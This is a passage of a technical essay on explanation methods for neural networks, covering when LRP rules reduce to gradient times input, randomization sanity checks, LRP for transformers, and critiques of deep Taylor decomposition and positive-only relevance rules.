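On the ring network, LRP-0 and Rescale with a zero reference both gave the heatmap (0.5, 1.25, −0.75) for class 1. These values match the coefficients of the class 1 logit, $0.5x_1+1.25x_2-0.75x_3$, because in a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0, the epsilon rule with a vanishing constant, and Rescale with a zero reference all compute the gradient of the logit times the input. Randomization test results for gradient times input therefore also apply to these rules, as long as the conditions of the proof hold.

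### The proof, layer by layer

Let $f$ be the logit to explain and $g_j=\partial f/\partial a_j$ its gradient with respect to the activation $a_j$ of unit $j$. Let $\phi$ be the unit's nonlinear function, so that $a_j=\phi(z_j)$. The claim is that LRP-0 gives every unit the relevance $R_j=a_jg_j$.

At the top this is trivial, because the logit's relevance is its own value and its gradient with respect to itself is 1. Suppose the claim holds for some layer. LRP-0 then gives unit $i$ in the layer below

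$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_jg_j=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,g_j .$$

An active ReLU outputs exactly what enters it, so $a_j/z_j=1$. An inactive one outputs zero, so the ratio is 0. The derivative of the ReLU takes the same two values in the same two cases, which makes the sum on the right the ordinary chain rule for $\partial f/\partial a_i$. So $R_i=a_ig_i$, and the argument repeats down to the pixels:

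$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation*, gave this proof and included max-pooling, where relevance and gradient both go only to the largest input. They concluded from it that, for any one image, a ReLU network performs the same calculation as some linear function, and that LRP-0 splits that function into its terms.

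The same result holds for the other two rules. The denominator of the epsilon rule approaches $z_j$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For Rescale, a zero reference in a network without biases produces zero at every unit, so the multiplier $\Delta y/\Delta z$ is again $a_j/z_j$. The last step multiplies by $x_i-0$.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes the epsilon rule, the Rescale rule and gradient times input in one scheme. Each method applies the chain rule with its own factor at the nonlinear functions, then multiplies the result by the input or by the input's difference from the reference.

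| Method | Factor at each nonlinear function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\phi'(z)$ | $x$ |
| LRP-0 | $\phi(z)/z$ | $x$ |
| Epsilon | $\phi(z)/(z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z))$ | $x$ |
| Rescale | $(\phi(z)-\phi(z^0))/(z-z^0)$ | $x-x^0$ |

The input (3, 2, 0), which has a bright, a medium and a black pixel, checks the proof better than (1, 1, 1), because multiplying the gradient by 1 doesn't change it. The hidden units have values of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the logit of class 1 is 4. LRP-0 gives the hidden units relevances of 4, 0.25 and −0.25. Hidden unit 1 passes 3, 1 and 0 to the inputs, hidden unit 2 passes −0.75, 1 and 0, and hidden unit 3 passes −0.75, 0.5 and 0. These add up to the heatmap (1.5, 2.5, 0), which equals the gradient (0.5, 1.25, −0.75) multiplied pixel by pixel with the input (3, 2, 0).

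### What happens when a condition fails

Biases affect the rules differently. The proof for LRP-0 still holds with biases, provided that $z_j$ in the denominator includes them. If hidden unit 1 has a bias of −2, its value and the logit both fall from 4 to 2. The gradient stays the same because the unit is still active, so LRP-0 still gives (1.5, 2.5, 0). These scores add up to 4 rather than 2 because the heatmap leaves out the bias's share of −2. The Rescale scores with a zero reference do change. On the reference, the unit's weighted sum is −2 and its output is 0, so its output rises by 2 while its sum rises by 4. The multiplier drops to 0.5 and the heatmap becomes (0, 2, 0), which adds up to the logit. An LRP program that leaves the bias out of the denominator would also return (0, 2, 0) here. A positive bias on the same unit would not change the Rescale scores, because the unit would be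 active on both inputs and the multiplier would still be 1.

The literature often conflates these conditions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* requires only ReLUs for the epsilon rule to match gradient times input, but requires the absence of biases for the match with DeepLIFT. Because Inception v3 has biases, gradient times input is only a proxy for DeepLIFT on that network, though it still equals LRP-0 exactly and is close to the epsilon rule when epsilon is small.

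A large epsilon breaks the equality even without biases, because each unit passes on only the fraction $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance. On the input (3, 2, 0) with $\varepsilon=0.25$, hidden unit 1 passes on 94% and the two weak units each pass on 67%. The heatmap becomes (1.72, 1.83, 0). Input 1 gains relevance even though the rule absorbs some at every step, because its negative shares come through the weak units, which pass on a smaller fraction. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the heatmap is (1.70, 1.46, 0), which reverses the order of the first two inputs. The calculation still uses the signed weights of every layer.

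The choice of rule can matter in practice. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that a training method that minimises the relevance of image backgrounds converged better with the epsilon rule than with LRP-0, gradient times input or the plain gradient. The epsilon rule also made the classifier more resistant to misleading backgrounds.

A non-zero reference changes both the multipliers and the final multiplication. For the input (3, 2, 0) and the reference (0, 0, 1), Rescale gives (1.17, 2.39, 0.69). The third pixel, which is black, has positive relevance because it is darker than its reference and a bright pixel there would have lowered the logit. Gradient times input always gives this pixel zero relevance, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value of zero. Whether zero means black depends on the preprocessing. The MNIST networks in *Towards better understanding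 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* take pixels scaled from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so for them a zero reference is a uniform grey.

For other nonlinear functions, the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ differs from the derivative. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z=2$, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so LRP-0 passes down far more than the gradient does. LRP-0 still agrees with zero-reference DeepLIFT if there are no biases, because the hyperbolic tangent is zero at zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large when $z$ is small. At $z=0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. In experiments with sigmoid and softplus units, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that the epsilon rule no longer produced meaningful heatmaps and concentrated relevance on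 a few features. DeepLIFT avoids these large ratios by subtracting the reference output before dividing.

### Why the outline survives randomization

The randomization test compares the original heatmap, $x_ig_i$, with $x_ig_i'$, where $g_i'$ is the gradient of the randomized network. Both heatmaps multiply the gradient by the same image, so black pixels stay at zero whatever the weights are, and bright pixels tend to keep large scores. Only the signs and the finer differences depend on the network.

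The ring network shows the effect on a small scale. If we replace the class 1 logit's weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 with the arbitrary values −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the heatmap for the input (3, 2, 0) changes from (1.5, 2.5, 0) to (−3, −0.5, 0). The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is −0.5 for signed values and +0.5 for absolute values. Three pixels are too few for these correlations to mean much, but the two scores differ for the same reason on a real image.

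In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the gradient times input heatmaps for Inception v3 still showed the structure of a bird after they had randomized several blocks, starting from the top. The absolute rank correlation, the structural similarity and the histogram-of-gradients score reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. On this network, the signed rank correlation curve coincided with that of the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the input and which they counted as passing the test. The structure also remained visible when they randomized single layers.

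They found the same for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the whole image scales every activation by the same factor and switches no unit on or off. With a black baseline of zeros, the gradient is therefore the same all along the line, and Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input. The curves of the two methods also coincided on the multilayer MNIST network.

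Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained networks to memorise random labels. The signs in both kinds of heatmap changed, but the shape of the digit remained clear. They remark that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation. To isolate the cause, they multiplied a fixed input by pairs of random vectors in place of gradients, and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when much of the input is zero.

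Kindermans and colleagues had already seen the effect of the input factor in a different experiment, in which they added increasing noise to MNIST digits and compared explanations of a small network. On clean digits the LRP-0 heatmap was very crisp, which they attributed partly to the zeros in the background. As the noise grew and the background was no longer zero, the heatmap deteriorated, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

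There is still a reason to multiply the gradient by the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that grow to a total of $1.05x_1+10x_2$. Someone deciding where to invest should use the gradient, which favours the second investment. Someone who holds 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, and wants to know where the total came from, needs gradient times input, which assigns 105,000 dollars to the first and 10,000 to the second. LRP and DeepLIFT are meant to answer the second question. A black pixel contributes nothing to a weighted sum whatever the weights are, so part of the heatmap should survive randomization, and it is a mistake to read that part as something the network has learned.

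### The dispute over signs

The first version of the randomization study had made a stronger claim. In the short workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both to the eye and by rank correlation, their only numerical score. They compared heatmaps for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and two methods that add noise to the input. They used Inception v3 and two MNIST networks, with 200 test images for each dataset, and the ImageNet images covered ten classes.

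They conjectured that heatmaps depend mostly on low-level features in the early layers, and that the architecture largely fixes those features before training. As support, they cited other researchers' report that a simple classifier can reach a 2% error on MNIST using features from a random three-layer convolutional network. They did not test LRP or DeepLIFT.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the workshop study's result came from two choices in its analysis. The study had discarded the signs of the scores before computing the rank correlation, and it had included pixels that must score zero because they are black in both the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly, who had both helped invent Integrated Gradients, limited their reply to that method on MNIST.

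Shared zeros alone can produce a high correlation. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both heatmaps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

When scores are ranked by absolute value, the pixels with zero scores rank below all the others in both heatmaps. This keeps the rank correlation high even though the other pixels are ordered differently. If half the pixels are zero, the correlation is 0.86, consistent with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found in a simulation. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, which gives a correlation of about 0.98 and explains why the workshop study found values close to 1. When the scores keep their signs, the zeros rank between the negative and positive scores and no longer raise the correlation.

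Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on 50 digits. When they kept the signs of the heatmap values, the correlation fell to 0. When they ignored the signs and left out black pixels, it dropped sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off around 0.4. They traced this remaining correlation to the input factor too. Two heatmaps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. A complete loss of the learned information would therefore give a value near 0.4 on this measure, rather than 0.

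They also drew the heatmaps with positive and negative scores in separate channels. As randomization progressed, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative, and connected strokes broke up into scattered pixels. The sum of the scores approached zero because it must equal the difference between the logits for the digit and the black baseline, which shrank. Rescaling the image to the full brightness range hides the change in the sum.

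The reply refutes the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights. It doesn't show that the heatmaps are trustworthy, as Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged. They also agreed that people look at pictures rather than correlations, and that the field needed better ways to draw those pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper later that year and addressed the criticism by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs. Adebayo and colleagues still maintained that properties such as the sum of the scores don't affect how a viewer perceives the image.

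The test therefore shows fairly clearly that the signed scores from LRP-0, the epsilon rule with a small epsilon, and zero-reference Rescale depend on the upper layers, and that much of what stays visible after randomization is the image itself. This dependence doesn't show that the signs are accurate, because signs that are partly noise would also change when the weights do. On Inception v3, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that all the gradient-based methods it tested, including the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT, were poor at predicting whether features raise or lower the output.

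### LRP for transformers

The proof does not cover the attention layers in transformers. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of value vectors, $O=AV$. The attention weights $A$ are a softmax of scores $Z$, which the layer computes from the same input as $V$. The output is therefore a product of two matrices that both depend on the input, whereas $W$ is a matrix of learned constants.

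CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights $A$ as constant. It assigns all relevance to the values, in proportion to their contributions $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). With constant $A$ the layer is linear, so the proof above applies again. At the attention step, CP-LRP with a negligible epsilon therefore equals gradient times input with the attention weights frozen during the backward pass.

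AttnLRP, from 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. For a product such as $2\times3=6$, gradient times input gives each factor 6, a total of 12. AttnLRP halves the shares to 3 and 3, which restores the total. For the softmax, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\Big(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

The softmax rule is exactly gradient times input, as we can see by substituting $R_{A_k}=A_kg_k$ and the softmax derivative $\partial A_k/\partial Z_i=A_k(\delta_{ik}-A_i)$, where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. AttnLRP is thus gradient times input with the signal halved at every product of two activations. You and colleagues describe the rules as locally conserving, but the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance in general. For example, if all scores $Z_i$ are equal, the portions add up to zero however much relevance arrives.

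The halving makes the relevances depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. take $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. A program that first multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, and one that first multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives 12, 6 and 6, although both compute 24. Gradient times input gives 24 to each input in either order. They then built two versions of a simplified attention network for MNIST, without a softmax, that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The AttnLRP heatmaps of the two had a correlation of 0.79, whereas a method that depends only on the function would reach 1.

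Their main comparison was with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit changes when one token is removed. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two film review datasets and averaged the correlation over the examples.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

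On SST's short sentences, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. A test that removes many tokens in order of relevance reversed the ranking of the two LRP methods on SST, putting AttnLRP slightly ahead. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect measure of a token's importance to the network, because masking a token can produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data.

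None of this tests whether the heatmaps depend on the later layers' weights. You et al. mention randomization checks as a standard tool but rely on removing tokens in their main experiments. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to steer models that answer questions about images and sounds. They measure how much of the image relevance falls inside the box around the relevant object, but a heatmap can score well on this measure without depending on the later layers.

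Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, come closer to a randomization test. They trained a transformer to predict how simulated cells respond when one gene changes, and applied LRP both to it and to models with random weights. One control kept the pretrained lower part and put an untrained network on top, much like a single step of cascading randomization. For the six genes that responded most strongly to each change, they counted how many of the simulation's true interactions the relevance scores recovered, rather than comparing the heatmaps with one another. After five rounds of training, the scores already did better than those from the random models, so relevance in this transformer reflects something the model learned. In this restricted test, the scores agreed no better with the true gene network than with suitably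 rewired versions of it. Against the full set of direct interactions, however, the relevance of the changed gene's normal expression level matched the true network significantly better than the rewired ones, though the match was modest. None of these three papers measures, in its main experiments, how similar a transformer's LRP heatmaps remain as the randomization moves down through its layers.

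## The case for favouring positive contributions

LRP-0, the epsilon rule and Rescale respond to the upper layers because they pass down every contribution with its sign. The researchers who developed LRP nevertheless recommend rules that favour positive contributions for many layers of a deep network. They argue on practical grounds that signed heatmaps of deep ReLU networks are noisy, and that z-plus, alpha-beta and gamma suppress the noise. They also justify z-plus theoretically by deriving it from deep Taylor decomposition.

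### Noise in signed heatmaps

The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant until a unit switches on or off. At that point the logit still changes continuously, but its gradient jumps. A linear region is a connected set of inputs that share one gradient. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so two almost identical images may have very different gradients in a deep network. Balduzzi and colleagues named this effect "shattered gradients" in 2017. In their overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), Montavon, Binder and colleagues cite it as a reason not to explain a network through its gradient, because the gradient is noisy even though the output is generally accurate.

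The ring network shows how LRP-0 inherits the problem. The input (2, 1.1, 0) gives hidden values of 2.55, 0.1 and 0.45 and a class 1 logit of 2.375. Lowering the second pixel to 0.9 switches hidden unit 2 off. The logit falls only to 2.175, but the LRP-0 heatmap jumps from (1, 1.38, 0) to (1.5, 0.68, 0), so the first pixel now has more relevance than the second. The z-plus heatmap barely changes, from (1.83, 0.55, 0) to (1.78, 0.40, 0).

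Hidden unit 2 causes the jump. At the first input its contributions are −1, 1.1 and 0, which nearly cancel. The unit's relevance is only 0.05, but LRP-0 splits it into −0.5 and 0.55, and both portions vanish when the unit switches off. The other rules pass much less through this unit:

| Rule | From hidden unit 2 to input 1 | From hidden unit 2 to input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | −0.13 | 0.14 |
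| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Z-plus | 0 | 0.05 |

A barely active unit receives little relevance, and under the z-plus rule it cannot amplify what it receives. The epsilon rule also limits amplification, so noise alone does not justify dropping negative contributions altogether. But an epsilon large enough to limit amplification also reduces the relevance passed on by every other weakly active unit.

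*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, as does gradient times input. Integrated Gradients and other smoothed methods share this property to a lesser degree. The paper also reports that several LRP variants clearly beat these methods in an occlusion test.

Montavon and colleagues had already seen gradient heatmaps get worse in deeper networks. They trained networks to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. With one hidden layer, the squared gradient assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. With two hidden layers, its heatmaps became noisy and incomplete, while those from the positive rules changed little.

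Montavon and colleagues then used z-plus in every layer but the first to explain two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. They got very similar heatmaps for the two networks and took this as evidence that the method works whatever the architecture. But a method that ignores the upper layers could produce the same similarity. They did notice that the heatmaps for GoogleNet, the more accurate network, put more relevance on the important parts of the object.

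### Bounds on the relevance values

In their 2025 analysis of value bounds, Binder and colleagues calculated how far apart the relevance values can lie in a network with $n$ layers. Their backward pass starts from a relevance of 1 instead of the logit. For ReLU networks, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on the range of values | Dependence on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | $1$ | None |
| Alpha-beta, $\beta>0$ | $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ | None |
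| Gamma, $\gamma\ge 4$ | $2^{n-1}b^{\,n-1}\left(b+\frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma-1}\right)$ with $b=\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt\gamma}$ | Only through a condition on the contributions |
| Gradient | $2\,\lVert W_1\rVert\cdots\lVert W_n\rVert$ | Grows with the size of the weights in every layer |

The condition for gamma is that a unit's negative contributions add up to less than $\sqrt\gamma$ times its positive ones. An active ReLU unit without a bias always meets this condition, because its positive contributions add up to more than its negative ones. Units with large positive biases or other activation functions may not meet it. Binder and colleagues did not check the condition in their experiments.

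A bound that doesn't depend on the weights can still be very large. For $\beta=1$ it is $3\cdot4^{n-1}$, which is 12 for two layers and more than three billion for 16. Some of this growth comes from the proof rather than the rule. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the bound approaches $2^{n-1}$, although the range at $\beta=0$ is only 1. The gamma bound also approaches $2^{n-1}$ as $\gamma$ goes to infinity and the rule turns into z-plus.

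The abstract also contrasts these results with the epsilon rule, but the main text proves no bound for that rule. The contrast is still plausible. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, a single portion can be as large as the unit's relevance times the contribution divided by $\varepsilon$, so larger weights allow larger portions. LRP-0 has no bound, because contributions can cancel to a sum arbitrarily close to zero.

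Binder and colleagues wanted the bounds in order to study averages. Some users average the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image, and need to know how many copies are enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random numbers, the average for one pixel lies within $t$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of copies is

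$$m=\frac{(\text{range})^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For z-plus, this gives 185 copies at a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, whatever the weights and depth. For alpha-beta with $\beta=1$, two layers multiply that number by 144. Even the z-plus figure has little practical value, because a typical ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels that share a total relevance of 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 is about 5,000 times the average pixel's relevance.

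Binder and colleagues made altered copies of 1,000 ImageNet images by adding noise or by changing the brightness and colours. For each image, they averaged the heatmaps of 25 to 100 copies and compared the averages from two separate batches. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per batch, the two averages were 447 times as far apart for the squared gradient as for z-plus. Nearly all of that gap was due to scale, since the ratio fell to 2.2 once the averages were scaled to the same length.

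The scaled ratios below compare LRP rules with gradient times input, the fairer comparison for signed LRP rules, using 25 noisy copies. A value above 1 means that gradient times input was less stable than the LRP rule.

| Network | Z-plus | Alpha-beta, $\beta=1$ | Gamma, $\gamma=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer) | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

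Z-plus was more stable than gradient times input in every setting. But alpha-beta with $\beta=1$ was slightly less stable than gradient times input on EfficientNet when the copies differed in brightness and colour, and gamma was less stable on the transformer for both kinds of alteration.

Stability alone is a weak reason to favour a method, because a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable. Binder and colleagues argue that the weight-free bounds explain why LRP heatmaps change so little in the randomization test. The bounds can only be part of the explanation, because they limit how large the values get but not which pixels receive them. For example, the heatmaps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) satisfy them equally well. Rank-one convergence is a more direct cause, because it brings different starting relevances towards the same heatmap.

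### Deriving the z-plus rule

When Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition, they wrote that the choice among LRP rules had been mainly heuristic. They wanted to derive the rules from the function the network computes.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a chosen point. If that point is a root $\tilde x$, where $f(\tilde x)=0$, the expansion splits the output into one term per pixel:

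$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

Each term can serve as the pixel's relevance. A good root for a picture of a building is the same picture with the building blurred out. For a whole network, though, searching for a nearby root is slow and may fail. The search may also end at an image that differs only imperceptibly from the original, which explains nothing. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand the relevance of one unit at a time.

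They first write the relevance of unit $j$ as a function of the activations below it. They assume that it equals the unit's activation times a positive factor $c_j$, and that this factor is constant:

$$R_j(a)=c_j\max\Big(0,\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j\Big).$$

Next they expand this function around a root $\tilde a$ at which the unit is exactly at its threshold, using the slope of the active side. Input $i$ receives

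$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=c_jw_{ij}(a_i-\tilde a_i).$$

The root still has to be chosen, and a unit with several inputs has infinitely many. The activations below come from ReLUs, so Montavon and colleagues allow only roots without negative entries. Starting from the actual activations, they leave every input with a negative weight alone and shrink all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ until the unit reaches its threshold:

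$$\tilde a_i=\begin{cases}(1-t)\,a_i & \text{if } w_{ij}>0\\ a_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad t=\frac{z_j}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}.$$

If the bias is zero or negative, $t$ lies between 0 and 1 for every active unit, so the root has no negative entries. The theory therefore excludes positive biases. CaffeNet and GoogleNet have positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treated each one as an extra input that can absorb relevance.

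Substituting the root into the expansion gives zero for every input with a negative weight, because those inputs did not move. An input with a positive weight receives $c_jw_{ij}\,t\,a_i$. Since $c_jz_j=R_j$, this equals

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}R_j,$$

which is the z-plus rule. All the portions are zero or positive, and they add up to $R_j$.

For the example unit with activations of 1 and weights 1, 0.5 and −0.5, $t$ is 2/3 and the root is (0.33, 0.33, 1). The unit has other roots without negative entries, and they lead to other rules:

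| Root point | Relevance of the three inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | LRP-0 |
| (0.33, 0.67, 1.33), the nearest root | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | $w^2$ |
| (0.33, 0.33, 1) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | Z-plus |

The third input's relevance is negative, positive or zero depending on the root, so restricting the domain doesn't settle the question. Montavon and colleagues also require heatmaps to be "consistent", with values that are never negative and add up to the output. This excludes LRP-0, but they acknowledge that it rests on the assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption is false for the example unit, where the third input lowers the activation. They also acknowledge that many different heatmaps are consistent, including one that gives every pixel the same relevance and one that gives all the relevance to the first pixel.

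### Testing the premises

Sixt and Landgraf examined the derivation in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. Elsewhere the gradient may be quite different, and the error has no bound. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root may lie, so the method is still confined to the tiny linear regions that made the gradient noisy.

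They then consider roots that stay constant within a linear region. This is a natural choice, since one search per region would be enough. In that case the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to

$$R(x)=R(\tilde x)+\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With a root of zero this is gradient times input again, although the purpose of deep Taylor decomposition was to find something more stable than the gradient.

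On the ring network with the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient for class 1 is (0.5, 1.25, −0.75). With zero relevance at the root, the formula gives the z-plus heatmap (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) only if the root is (0.11, 0.64, 1.15). Hidden unit 1 is off at that root, so the root is in a different linear region from the input and the formula doesn't apply.

The entries of the z-plus root are fractions of the current activations, so the root changes with the input. Expanding the next layer down requires differentiating the relevance above, which adds the root's own derivative to the result. The theory restricts where the root may lie but not how it changes with the input. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of how the root changes can justify any heatmap. They contrast this with Shapley values, the only solution that satisfies a set of four axioms.

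This objection concerns the theory, and z-plus is still a definite rule that gives one heatmap per image and class. But if the theory could have produced any rival heatmap, deriving z-plus from it is not evidence that z-plus is right. The 2019 overview is no stricter about the choice of rule, advising users to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

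Montavon and colleagues avoid the extra derivative by treating the factor $c_j$ as constant, arguing that it depends only weakly on the activations below. In at least one case in the ring network, the factor is far from constant over the distance the expansion covers. At the input (1, 1, 1), hidden unit 1 has a relevance of 0.67 and an activation of 1, so $c_1$ is 0.67. At that unit's z-plus root, (0.33, 0.33, 1), the class 1 logit is −0.17 and the same calculation gives a $c_1$ of −0.5, or 0 if a final ReLU cuts off negative outputs.

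Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots fall in the right linear region. They used an untrained network with three layers, ten units in each and no positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs. They then checked whether the network had the same gradient at each root as at the input. The gradients would always match if the roots were valid, but none of the rules they tested reached 100%, and for the gamma rule with $\gamma=1$ they matched in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases the network's output at the root was identical to its output at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output at all.

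Points in the same region always have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the true figures can only be lower. A tiny random network is weak evidence of how often the roots fail in a trained classifier, but Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample. They expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would allow roots anywhere, but each layer would then add another order of derivatives.

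### What the heatmaps still show

Defenders of LRP cite empirical results. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) tested explanation methods on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Because the correct object is known for each question, they could measure whether a heatmap marks it. Heatmaps made with the z-plus rule did so particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the insensitivity Sixt and colleagues found in 2019 might matter mainly in very deep networks.

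Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a similar network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. For 1,000 cases, they compared the z-plus heatmap for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and for a different question about the same scene. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing only the answer made no visible difference to the heatmap.

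Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the network's design. The network divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid of features, forms every pair of grid positions and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Training aligns the image features with the question encoding, so positions that match the question produce stronger activations in later layers, and z-plus sends more relevance to them. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object regardless of which answer it is supposed to explain. They argue that if someone retrained the final layers to give different answers, the heatmap would not reveal the change.

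Montavon, Samek and Müller, who helped develop LRP, noted a related problem in a 2018 tutorial. They advised using few fully connected layers, because relevance could otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept as it propagated back through the network.

Without the Taylor derivation, z-plus keeps the properties that follow from its formula, including its stability when a unit crosses its threshold. Its scores on CLEVR and in occlusion tests also stand, since they don't depend on how anyone derived the rule. But z-plus can no longer support the claim, made by Holzinger and colleagues in 2022, that LRP is trustworthy because of its theoretical basis. Binder, who helped invent LRP, and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the reasons for its good scores are not yet sufficiently understood. On the CLEVR evidence, a z-plus heatmap can help show where in a scene the network found features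 that match the question, but not why it answered "sphere" rather than "cube".

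## Why positive-only rules lose the influence of later layers

A z-plus heatmap barely changes when a unit crosses its threshold, and Sixt and colleagues argue that the same is true when someone replaces the upper layers. The rule makes each layer of the backward pass a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices is close to rank one, so it maps every starting vector to nearly the same direction. The upper layers supply only the starting vector, so they can change the heatmap's scale or sign but hardly its pattern.

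This is a theorem only for rules without negative portions. For the common alpha-beta setting with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the evidence comes from experiments.

### The backward pass as a chain of matrices

Let $Z_l$ be the matrix that passes relevance from layer $l+1$ down to layer $l$, with one column for each upper unit, like the matrix $P$ of the ring network. With the pixels as layer 1 and the logits as layer $n+1$, the heatmap is

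$$R^{(1)}=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,R^{(n+1)}.$$

While a cascade has randomized only the weights above layer $k+1$, the matrices $Z_1$ to $Z_k$ stay the same, and the upper layers affect the heatmap only through the vector $v$ of relevances that arrive at layer $k+1$:

$$R^{(1)}=C_kv,\qquad C_k=Z_1\cdots Z_k .$$

A rank-one matrix has the form $C_k=c\,\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^Tv)\,c$, which is the pattern $c$ times a single number. The pattern depends on the image and the lower layers, and the upper layers can change only the number. Most software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which usually removes the size of that number and keeps only its sign.

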